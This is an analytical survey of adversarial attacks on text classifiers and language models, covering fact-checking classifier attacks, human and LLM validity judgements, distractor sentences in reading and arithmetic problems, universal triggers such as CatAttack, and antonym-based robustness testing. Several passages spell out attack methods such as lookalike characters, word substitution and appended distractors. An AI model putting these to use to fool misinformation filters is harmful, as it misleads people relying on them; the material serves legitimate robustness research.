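Small changes do more harm in fact-checking, since changing a year changes the claim. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. For each text, the organisers multiplied three numbers: 1 if the classifier's prediction changed and 0 if it didn't, similarity in meaning, measured by BLEURT, and similarity in spelling. A team's score was the average of these products.

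Human judges then checked 100 successful texts from each team, all from the fact-checking task, where the target was a version of RoBERTa given extra training on adversarial texts. The judges saw each altered text beside its original, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether it kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it, and estimates how often each team both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning.

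| Team | Automatic score on this task | Classifier fooled | Meaning kept, among successes | Fooled with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The human judges ranked the two teams with the best automatic scores last and the two with the worst first. The order in the last column differs from both, because SINAI's careful attack failed half the time.

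TextTrojaners, the team of Fazla and colleagues, developed BeamAttack. Its texts had an average BLEURT similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.89 for SINAI's. The two teams' texts differed by 0.05 on this automatic measure but by 92 percentage points in human judgement.

The methods explain the result. SINAI replaced letters with lookalike characters, such as "l" with "1", so the sentence kept its meaning. BeamAttack took words from a language model that uses only the surrounding text, and kept those that changed the classifier's output most. It turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Across all five tasks, it inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times. Fazla and colleagues suspect that these words acted as signals of factual or commercial content.

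The judges assessed meaning, not the label. They found that 63% of BeamAttack's texts had changed meaning, but the classifier was not necessarily right to change its answer in all of those cases. If a claim gives the wrong year for an event and the attack substitutes another wrong year, the meaning has changed but the claim is still false. SINAI's 99% also doesn't show that its changes were invisible. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers may distrust a message with oddly shaped letters, but nobody measured this. The first two judges also had some trouble agreeing. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third judge settled their disputes.

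### Benchmarks that keep only what people accept

Researchers can have people remove invalid automatically generated texts before testing a model. The best-known collection made this way is AdvGLUE, a harder version of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), researchers applied 14 attacks to GLUE tasks and paid crowd workers to check the results. *Adversarial GLUE* reports that around 90% of the texts either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. The researchers filtered these out, and the project's website describes the remaining examples as ones on which annotators strongly agree.

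AdvGLUE's 90% is much higher than the 28% of answers that differed from the dataset's label in the survey of nine attacks. But the 90% combines two kinds of failure, and requiring agreement is stricter than counting single answers. Suppose that three people label each text independently, and that a text is kept only if all three give the dataset's label. At the survey's rates, 0.719³ or 37% of the altered texts would be kept, and only 0.888³ or 70% of the unaltered ones. In reality, people tend to have trouble with the same texts, so more would be kept. Still, any strict filter discards some unaltered texts, so part of AdvGLUE's 90% may reflect ordinary ambiguity.

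The language models of 2021 still performed poorly on the texts that remained after filtering. Their wrong answers on those texts are much better evidence of real errors than an attack's success rate before filtering. But a filtered benchmark does not show how often an attack produces a valid text, because the invalid texts have been removed.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) came to the same conclusion about automatic attacks when they built a Tibetan benchmark for *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*. They first discarded every text in which character edits exceeded a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant that five seconds of careful attention revealed only a slight change in appearance or meaning. They kept a text if all three annotators gave it 4 or 5.

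Nobody had to label the texts, so this filter is closer to a test of imperceptibility or meaning. Three versions of the multilingual model CINO got only 56% to 57% of the texts that passed the filter right, although the attacks had targeted a different model. Cao and colleagues also expect benchmarks to become outdated, because later models may be immune to texts that fooled earlier ones.

Sung, Gor and colleagues share this concern in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* They think an adversarial dataset should consist of items that people get right and models get wrong. By this standard, an item that confuses everyone is a bad question, and an item that models have learned to answer is no longer adversarial. Their score, AdvScore, measures how adversarial a dataset is by comparing the abilities of people and models on it, and identifies poor items.

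### Degrees of suspicion

An altered text can keep its label and still look strange, which matters when readers have to trust the text. In the survey of nine attacks, people believed that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. When they suspected a text, they could identify 45% of the changed words, or 52% if they knew how many words had changed. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found unclear, but 25.5% of those they found very clear.

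Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%). These two figures may have been swapped. Participants were asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and a swap would happen if "yes" was taken to mean that there were errors. Another result also suggests a swap. BERT-Attack's texts reportedly contained the fewest errors, but people who saw them beside the originals said that errors had been added more often than they did for any other attack.

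A yes-or-no question also fails to record how sure people are. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) therefore asked people to rate texts from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected ratings for 3,015 film-review sentences, a fifth of them unaltered. The rest came from four attacks, including one by Pruthi and colleagues that introduces typos.

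| Texts | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Pruthi and colleagues (typos) | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as "suspicious", 27% of the altered texts are suspicious, and if every rating above 1 counts, 71% are. Tonni and colleagues note that the looser rule comes closer to the 60.33% of the earlier survey, but it also makes 61% of the unaltered texts suspicious, compared with 21.43% in that survey. Under either rule, the share is only 10 percentage points higher for altered texts than for unaltered ones, whereas the earlier gap was 39 points. One possible reason is that the earlier survey deliberately included many texts with a large share of changed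 words, and suspicion rises with the number of changes.

The raters often disagreed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. To measure disagreement, Tonni and colleagues took the average distance of the three ratings from their median. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have a median of 2 and distances of 1, 0 and 2, so the average is 1. The highest possible value is 1.33, and the average over all sentences was 0.61, which they describe as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and the maximum. But it is not far below the average of about 0.70 that three people would get by drawing ratings at random, in the proportions the raters used overall.

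So one person's suspicion is weak evidence about whether a text was altered, though averages over hundreds of texts still differ between attacks. Some human writing also looks artificial. In the earlier data of Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine review that mentions a "tearjerker" and a "heavy irish brogue".

Tonni and colleagues found almost no correlation between suspicion and any of the automatic similarity measures they tried, so a similarity threshold cannot control suspicion. They trained a program to predict people's suspicion ratings and added it to TextFooler as another constraint. In 18 of 23 pairs of texts, most judges found the constrained version more human.

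Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, then looked for the changes that readers find odd. This time people saw TextFooler's versions beside the originals, with the changed words marked, and rated the difference from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The researchers examined three kinds of change in 1,800 customer reviews from the website Trustpilot:

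- names, as when cables imported from "the us and china" came from "the us and porcelain"
- word forms that do not fit, such as "technician" for "technical"
- foreign words, such as the French "lois" (laws) for "bill"

Only changed names made a statistically reliable difference, with an average rating of 3.12 compared with 2.82 overall. All three kinds together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. Seeing the original did not help people agree. The disagreement score was 0.62, almost the same as for suspicion.

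The researchers then blocked all three kinds of change, generated new versions of the 449 worst-rated texts and had people rate them. The ratings improved for 247. We would expect some improvement even without a change in method, because most of the texts had only one rating, and a text that one person rates harshly will often get a milder rating from the next.

### Language models as judges

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model to label the texts instead. Guo and colleagues did this for their synonym attack LBA and four older attacks. They gave GPT-4o the altered texts that had fooled BERT and counted how often it returned the original label. They also asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts per attack from each of two datasets.

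| Attack | Single sentences: GPT-4o | Single sentences: volunteers | Whole reviews: GPT-4o | Whole reviews: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The averages never differ by more than 4.2 percentage points, which is encouraging, but they do not show that GPT-4o and the volunteers agree about particular texts. They judged different sets of texts, because the attacks could send more queries to BERT when producing the volunteers' set. Even on the same texts, two judges who each accept 66% could disagree about as many as 68%. Sharma and colleagues compared verdicts on the same items and found that a language model agreed with people less about whether a question had kept its meaning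 than about whether an answer was faithful.

GPT-4o's answers show the same contrast between label and meaning. It assigned the original topic to 87.4% of the news items altered by LBA but marked only 15.5% of them as fully understood. A few surviving words may be enough to identify a sports story even when the rest is unclear.

A language model is a less independent judge than a person because it is also a classifier that altered texts may fool. If the judge shares a weakness with the model under attack, both will give the same wrong label, and the researchers will conclude that the correct label has changed. If the judge is the attacked model itself, f(x') and O(x') are always the same, so no attack can succeed. Guo and colleagues avoided this last problem by having GPT-4o judge texts that had fooled BERT.

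Language models have so far been weaker at predicting suspicion. Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate texts on their five-point scale, and it was better at detecting altered texts than at reproducing people's ratings. Their best predictor, which used GPT-4's ratings among many other measurements, reached a correlation of 0.515 with human judgement. The raters agreed too little with one another for any predictor to come close to 1.

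### When readers disagree about the label

The notation O(x) suggests that competent readers give one answer. But for 11% of the unaltered reviews in the survey of nine attacks, a reader's answer differed from the dataset's label. Some dataset labels record the writer's opinion rather than a reader's judgement. Xu and colleagues, for example, labelled a Yelp review positive if its writer had given at least four stars and negative if two or fewer. A careful reader of a lukewarm review may misjudge what its writer thought of the restaurant.

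Nearly every text in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues was judged only once, so the results can be used to estimate how often an attack changes the label, but not to settle the label of any particular text. BAE's 55.4% could mean that it clearly reversed the label of almost half the reviews, or that it left most of them so vague that readers split evenly.

When several readers label each text, researchers need a rule for combining their answers, and the rule can determine whether an attack counts. Suppose nine out of ten readers call the original review positive, six out of ten call the altered version positive, and the model switches from "positive" to "negative". If the majority decides, the label has stayed the same and the model is wrong. If readers must be unanimous, neither version has a label and the case is excluded. Comparing the shares directly shows that the review has become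 much less clearly positive and that the model's new answer matches that of four readers in ten, so it is hardly a blatant error. Requiring unanimity gives the most certainty that the model's errors are real, but it restricts the test to texts that people find easy to label.

For some tasks, readers cannot supply the label. The classifier that Tonni and colleagues attacked with the Trustpilot reviews predicted whether the reviewer was a man or a woman, and TextFooler reduced its accuracy from 81.9% to 8.8%. The correct label is a fact about the writer that no rewording can change, so requiring attacks to preserve the label rules out nothing, not even word salad. Such attacks have a legitimate use, since they can help people hide private information about themselves.

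## Irrelevant sentences added to a passage: new content, same answer

An attacker can also add to a text without changing its existing words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested programs that answer questions about a passage. To each passage they added a sentence that looked like an answer but was about someone or something else. People could usually still find the right answer, but all sixteen systems in the study did much worse.

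Jia and Liang ran their experiments on SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a string of words in its paragraph. They write an item as (p, q, a), for paragraph, question and answer, and their attack turns it into (p + s, q, a), where s is a new sentence at the end of the paragraph. They call the result valid if a person would still judge a to be the correct answer, which is the test of label preservation.

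### How to build the added sentence

One paragraph says that in January 1880 Nikola Tesla's uncles raised money to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the answer is "Prague". The main attack, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces names and numbers with close neighbours in an embedding space, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. Here "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
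2. The program chooses a false answer of the same type as the correct one, in this case "Chicago".
3. A set of about 50 hand-written rules combines the changed question and the false answer into a statement, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

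AddSent then tries the remaining versions (at most five) and keeps the one that makes the system give the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random and needs no access to the system.

Another variant, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the expected score of the system's answer. This requires the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon works the same way but uses only common words.

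### How systems and people scored

SQuAD gives partial credit through a score called F1. Like chrF, it combines precision (P) and recall (R), but it counts whole words and gives the two equal weight:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The answer "for Prague" instead of "Prague" has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. Jia and Liang developed their attacks on four systems and then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more. The table shows average F1 scores.

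| Passages | Four main systems | All sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | – | – |
| AddAny | 6.7 | – | – |

People's scores also fell by 13.1 points under AddSent, but much of this drop comes from keeping the worst of several results for each question. If people got 92.6% of the original questions right and five groups answered each question independently, all five would be right only 0.926⁵ = 68% of the time, even with no added sentence. The actual effect is smaller because people tend to miss the same questions and some questions have fewer than five versions. AddOneSent does not keep the worst of several results, so its 3.4-point drop is a better measure of how much the added sentences mislead people.

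The wrong answers support the same conclusion. When one of the four main systems failed under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with only 27.3% for people who answered wrongly.

Jia and Liang also checked by hand whether the added sentences had changed the correct answers. In 100 failures of one system under AddSent, they found one added sentence that could be read as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found none in 100 failures under AddAny. Nearly all the recorded failures were therefore real errors, which was not true of the synonym attacks on BERT.

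Training on such sentences gave little general protection. It raised one system's score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang used different false answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph, the trained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

### Which tests the new passage passes

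The addition changes what the text says but not the correct answer, as with the film review that gained a sentence about the cinema. A reader may also wonder why an article about Tesla mentions Tadakatsu, and AddAny's gibberish would make almost anyone suspicious. Label preservation is the only one of the four tests that both attacks clearly pass.

Whether an added sentence preserves the correct answer depends on the task. A fact about Tadakatsu cannot change which city Tesla moved to, and the passage still contains all its original information about Tesla, so the answer stays the same. But the same sentence would change the correct translation of the passage, and it could change the answer to "How many people does the passage mention?"

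People often accept such additions when they judge meaning less strictly. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) used a language model to add distracting material to multiple-choice questions, and asked five students to compare 800 altered questions with the originals. Across four datasets, the students judged that 87.0% to 94.0% of the pairs had the same meaning and 91.0% to 99.0% had the same answer. The figure for answers was higher in every dataset, as expected if label preservation is the looser test. The high figures for meaning suggest that the students were judging whether the two versions asked the same thing, rather than whether they contained the same information.

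### Too stable, or too quick to change?

Jia and Liang call the reading systems' weakness "overstability" and contrast it with the oversensitivity of image classifiers. An oversensitive classifier labels two pictures of the same thing differently because of a tiny change. An overstable reading system treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent, although only the sentence about Tesla would answer the question.

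This description compares two sentences, whereas "fickle" and "obstinate" describe a system's answers to two whole inputs, here the passage with and without the addition. The error is fickle because the system switches its answer to "Chicago" even though the correct answer is "Prague" both times.

The same weakness could also cause an obstinate error, in which a system keeps its answer when it should change it. Suppose a passage did say that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880, and someone edited that sentence to be about Tadakatsu in 1881. The passage would no longer answer the question, but the system might still return "Chicago".

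### Irrelevant statements in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) later applied the idea to arithmetic in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They started from 100 fairly easy problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence at a time, which produced 58,052 problems called GSM-IC. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence says that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which implies that he is only 14 years older than Claire. Jessica is 24 with or without this sentence.

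Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the solutions. They then tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, using several prompts that asked for step-by-step work. The models solved every altered version of at most 18% of the problems they had solved with a basic prompt. This measure is strict, since a model with a 95% chance of solving each of 40 versions, independently, would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

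The size of the added numbers made little difference, but word overlap between the added sentence and the problem mattered, much as in reading comprehension. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information improved their results. Training can also help, and more broadly than Jia and Liang had found. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant material. Training on strong distractions improved models even on problems unlike the training data.

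*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used statements that sound more relevant. The resulting dataset, GSM-NoOp, is named after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

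| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem that lacked the irrelevant statement. Most of the models they report on did not recover their lost accuracy, though some weaker models improved a good deal. They conclude that language models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

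### One sentence for every problem

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) instead searched for fixed strings of words that would produce a chosen false answer when added to any SQuAD passage. The strings worked on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions put to BiDAF, one of the systems Jia and Liang attacked.

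Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for similar additions to maths problems. Their method, CatAttack, used GPT-4o to revise each problem until DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, got it wrong. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the revised problems also seemed to make DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, fail. When the researchers checked these 114 by hand, only 60% still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. So about 48% of the apparent successes against R1 were errors on a problem whose meaning had not changed.

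From the successful attacks they took three sentences that could follow any problem:

- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives
- the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts would include at least one error 4.4% of the time, even if the sentences had no effect. Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the rate from chance alone is probably lower than 4.4%.

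Added on its own, the savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled it. The sentence about cats left it unchanged, if the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples. Yet Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

One of their printed examples is also doubtful. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. After the question about 175 was added, the model's answer changed from 171.43 to 160. If J and B are the two weights, B − 3J = B/4 gives B = 4J, and since J + B = 200, Bob weighs 160 pounds. Unless the problem contains a misprint, the added question changed a wrong answer to the correct one.

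### Would a person make the same mistake?

In another problem, Kim spends 25,000 dollars to open a shop, has monthly expenses of 1,500 dollars and takes ten months to recover the cost, so the monthly revenue is 4,000 dollars. With the savings advice added, the model answered 4,625. Kim would need that revenue to save a fifth of the profit and still recover the cost in ten months, so the model seems to have read the advice as a condition of the problem.

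Some critics think this is a reasonable way to read. In ordinary conversation, people expect one another to say only what is relevant, a principle associated with the philosopher Paul Grice. The blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) applies this principle to the kiwi question, noting that if a friend mentions that five kiwis were small, the listener may infer that small ones don't count. People learn at school that test questions break this rule. When the blogger told ChatGPT that the question came from a test and might contain misleading information, it answered 190. That was only one trial, but it fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that a similar instruction helps.

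Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, that people write maths to communicate, and that logically superfluous information can affect how a reader interprets it. If competent readers would leave out the small kiwis, the added statement has changed the correct label, and answering 185 is not an error. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model responsible for such failures, defines the added clause as one that contains nothing "a competent reasoner should use". The objection is that, for some clauses, this definition assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

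*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the objection with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Across all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classed only 117 of the new statements as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those 117 statements, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

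GPT-5.5 rejected statements of different kinds. One said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three. This changes the total, so a model that adjusts its answer is right. Another said that last season the same bags had held 8 kilograms each, which most careful readers would probably ignore. By rejecting statements like the second, the filter may have removed real model errors along with the unfair questions.

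The judges were also language models, so they may misjudge the same statements that mislead the models under test. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the statements, while Claude Opus 4.6, the second judge, kept 36%, and the two agreed only weakly. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero under either judge. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these models ignore plainly irrelevant statements in school arithmetic, but it does not show that all their other errors were reasonable.

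*BanglaMATH* (2025) added one irrelevant number to school problems in Bangla and found that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 handled the altered problems reliably. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested models up to GPT-5 on 287 problems. The newest models solved standard problems almost perfectly but still had trouble when the real-world setting was problematic or made no sense.

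The best way to answer the objection is to test people on the same questions and see how many of the systems' errors they share. In reading comprehension, adding one sentence to the passage lowered the average score of the sixteen systems by 28.8 points and that of people by 3.4, so misreadings that people share can explain only a small part of the systems' losses.

The reply is weaker for arithmetic. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, solve fewer problems, so people would probably lose some points on GSM-IC too. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that changing the names in a problem should not trouble a schoolchild who understands the maths. That expectation concerns changed names, so it does not show how many schoolchildren would subtract the small kiwis.

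Some errors are hard to excuse even without human scores for comparison. In another GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, although the question was about today's price.

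## Antonym swaps and nonsense: errors on inputs whose meaning has changed

The sentences that Jia and Liang added to a passage did not change the correct answer, but other edits do, such as replacing "A brilliant film" with "A dreadful film". An attacker who uses such edits succeeds when the model's answer stays the same. An edit can also damage a text so badly that it no longer has a correct answer, and then it is unclear whether any answer counts as a mistake.

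### Fickle and obstinate errors

Chen and colleagues define both kinds of error by starting from a text x that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), and allowing only certain changes to it.

- Fickle: f(x') ≠ f(x) and O(x') = O(x)
- Obstinate: f(x') = f(x) and O(x') ≠ O(x)

Fickle and obstinate adversarial examples both meet the general condition for an error, f(x') ≠ O(x'). In the fickle case, f(x') ≠ f(x) = O(x) = O(x'). In the obstinate case, f(x') = f(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x').

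If a task has only two labels, every error on an altered version of a correctly classified text is either fickle or obstinate. With three labels, an error can be neither, because the correct label and the model's prediction can both change and still differ. For example, an edit might change the correct label of a sentence pair from "entailment" to "contradiction" while the model's prediction changes from "entailment" to "neutral".

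Chen and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with a version of BERT that classifies whether two Quora questions are duplicates. The model correctly classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question changed the prediction to "non-duplicate", which is a fickle error. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one question left the prediction at "duplicate" and raised the confidence to 97.6%. This error is obstinate, because one question now asks what the systems have in common and the other asks how they differ.

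An obstinate example fails label preservation by definition, and therefore fails imperceptibility too. In most tasks it also fails meaning preservation, so non-suspicion is the only one of the four tests such examples can routinely pass.

### One mistake, two starting points

Testing for both kinds of error in text goes back to Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. They sorted edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change", based on whether the system's reply should change. A customer who says "I don't want some coffee" should not get the same reply as one who says "I want some coffee". Niu and Bansal acknowledge that an altered request may not call for any particular action, but the tester only needs to know that the old reply is now wrong.

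They tested two dialogue systems trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. A program negated a verb in each message or replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall". The researchers scored each reply by how many technical terms it shared with a human reply to the original message. Neither edit changed the scores significantly, so the researchers concluded that both systems did not respond to the change in meaning. This is weak evidence, because the scores were at most about 6 out of 100 even for unaltered messages and could not have fallen much.

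Their comparison of old and new replies is more informative. One of the systems, VHRED, changed its replies more when the program replaced words with paraphrases, which should not have affected the reply, than when a negation reversed the meaning. The average embedding similarity between old and new replies was 0.58 after paraphrasing and 0.69 after negation.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied obstinate errors in image classifiers. They built a network that can also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They used it to make pictures of quite different things to which the network assigned exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

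They also point out that one input can be both kinds of adversarial example. Suppose a classifier labels "A dreadful film" as positive. The error is obstinate if the attacker started from "A brilliant film", which the classifier correctly labels positive, and fickle if the attacker started from "A terrible film", which it correctly labels negative. The text and the wrong answer are the same either way, so it would be odd to call the answer an error only when the attacker started from "terrible".

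Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change because obstinate examples would otherwise be trivial to find. Without a limit, any negative review that a classifier mislabels as positive would count as an obstinate version of every positive review it labels correctly. If the original and changed texts differ by only one word, the tester also learns which difference the model missed.

### When the nearest text has a different label

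Tramèr and colleagues explain why protecting a model against fickle errors can make obstinate errors more likely. Since a perfect distance measure is unattainable, any practical one is "misaligned" with the correct labels, meaning some inputs that keep the label of x are further from x than some that lose it.

The usual defence trains a model to give the same answer to every input within a distance ε of an input x. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different correct label. If ε is smaller than ε*, the model has no protection against inputs farther than ε from x that keep the label, but if ε is larger, the training teaches the model to give a wrong answer to at least one input.

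The chrF scores for the election sentence show the same problem in text. Changing "win" to "lost" gave a score of 0.76, while two harmless typos gave 0.65. A system that learns to ignore every change scoring at least 0.65 will also ignore the reversed election result. If the minimum score is raised to 0.80, the training no longer covers the typos.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It makes no fickle errors, because no edit can change its answer, but it is useless as a classifier.

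Experiments on handwritten digits found the effect in real models. One published model was mathematically proven to keep its original, correct label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the model's labels matched those of human judges on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the label would stay the same, and the judges now saw different digits. On automatically altered digits that people now labeled differently, an ordinarily trained network matched the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for the worst of the hardened models.

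### Training against synonyms, testing with antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words in the training texts with near neighbours in an embedding space. They then ran two attacks. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's answer changed. The antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the answer stayed the same.

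They compared SAFER with normal training, A2T (a more traditional method that trains on successful synonym attacks), and their own method, balanced adversarial training. Balanced training uses both synonym and antonym swaps. It moves the model's internal representation of a text closer to that of the synonym version and away from that of the antonym version. The table shows the better of the two variants of balanced training.

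| Model | Training | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
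| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much harder to fool with synonyms but somewhat easier to fool with antonyms. Balanced training greatly reduced the success of the antonym attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most a fraction of a point. However, it protected much less well against synonyms than SAFER did. On BERT, the synonym attack succeeded 25.7% of the time after balanced training, compared with 10.6% after SAFER. Both balanced training and the antonym attack used antonyms from WordNet, so the results do not show how well the protection extends to other changes of meaning.

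The trade-off is less general than the SAFER results suggest. On MultiNLI, A2T also reduced the success of synonym attacks, but antonym attacks succeeded about as often as after normal training. On the Quora questions, A2T lowered the antonym attack's success rate on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3% but raised it slightly on RoBERTa. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found that SAFER made the models more vulnerable on the Quora questions but found no significant trade-off on MultiNLI.

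It is also unclear how many of the antonym successes were errors. Chen and colleagues warn that an antonym does not always change the correct label, as in their example of good or bad weather. They reduced the problem by attacking only pairs whose label an antonym was likely to change, which excluded "neutral" pairs and questions that were not duplicates. But an attack program that searches for unchanged answers will tend to find antonyms that don't change the correct label. Suppose a text has three words with antonyms, and each swap has a 20% chance of leaving the correct label unchanged. If the swaps are independent, the chance that at least one leaves it unchanged is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A program that can try all three could then "fool" a perfect model on about half of such texts.

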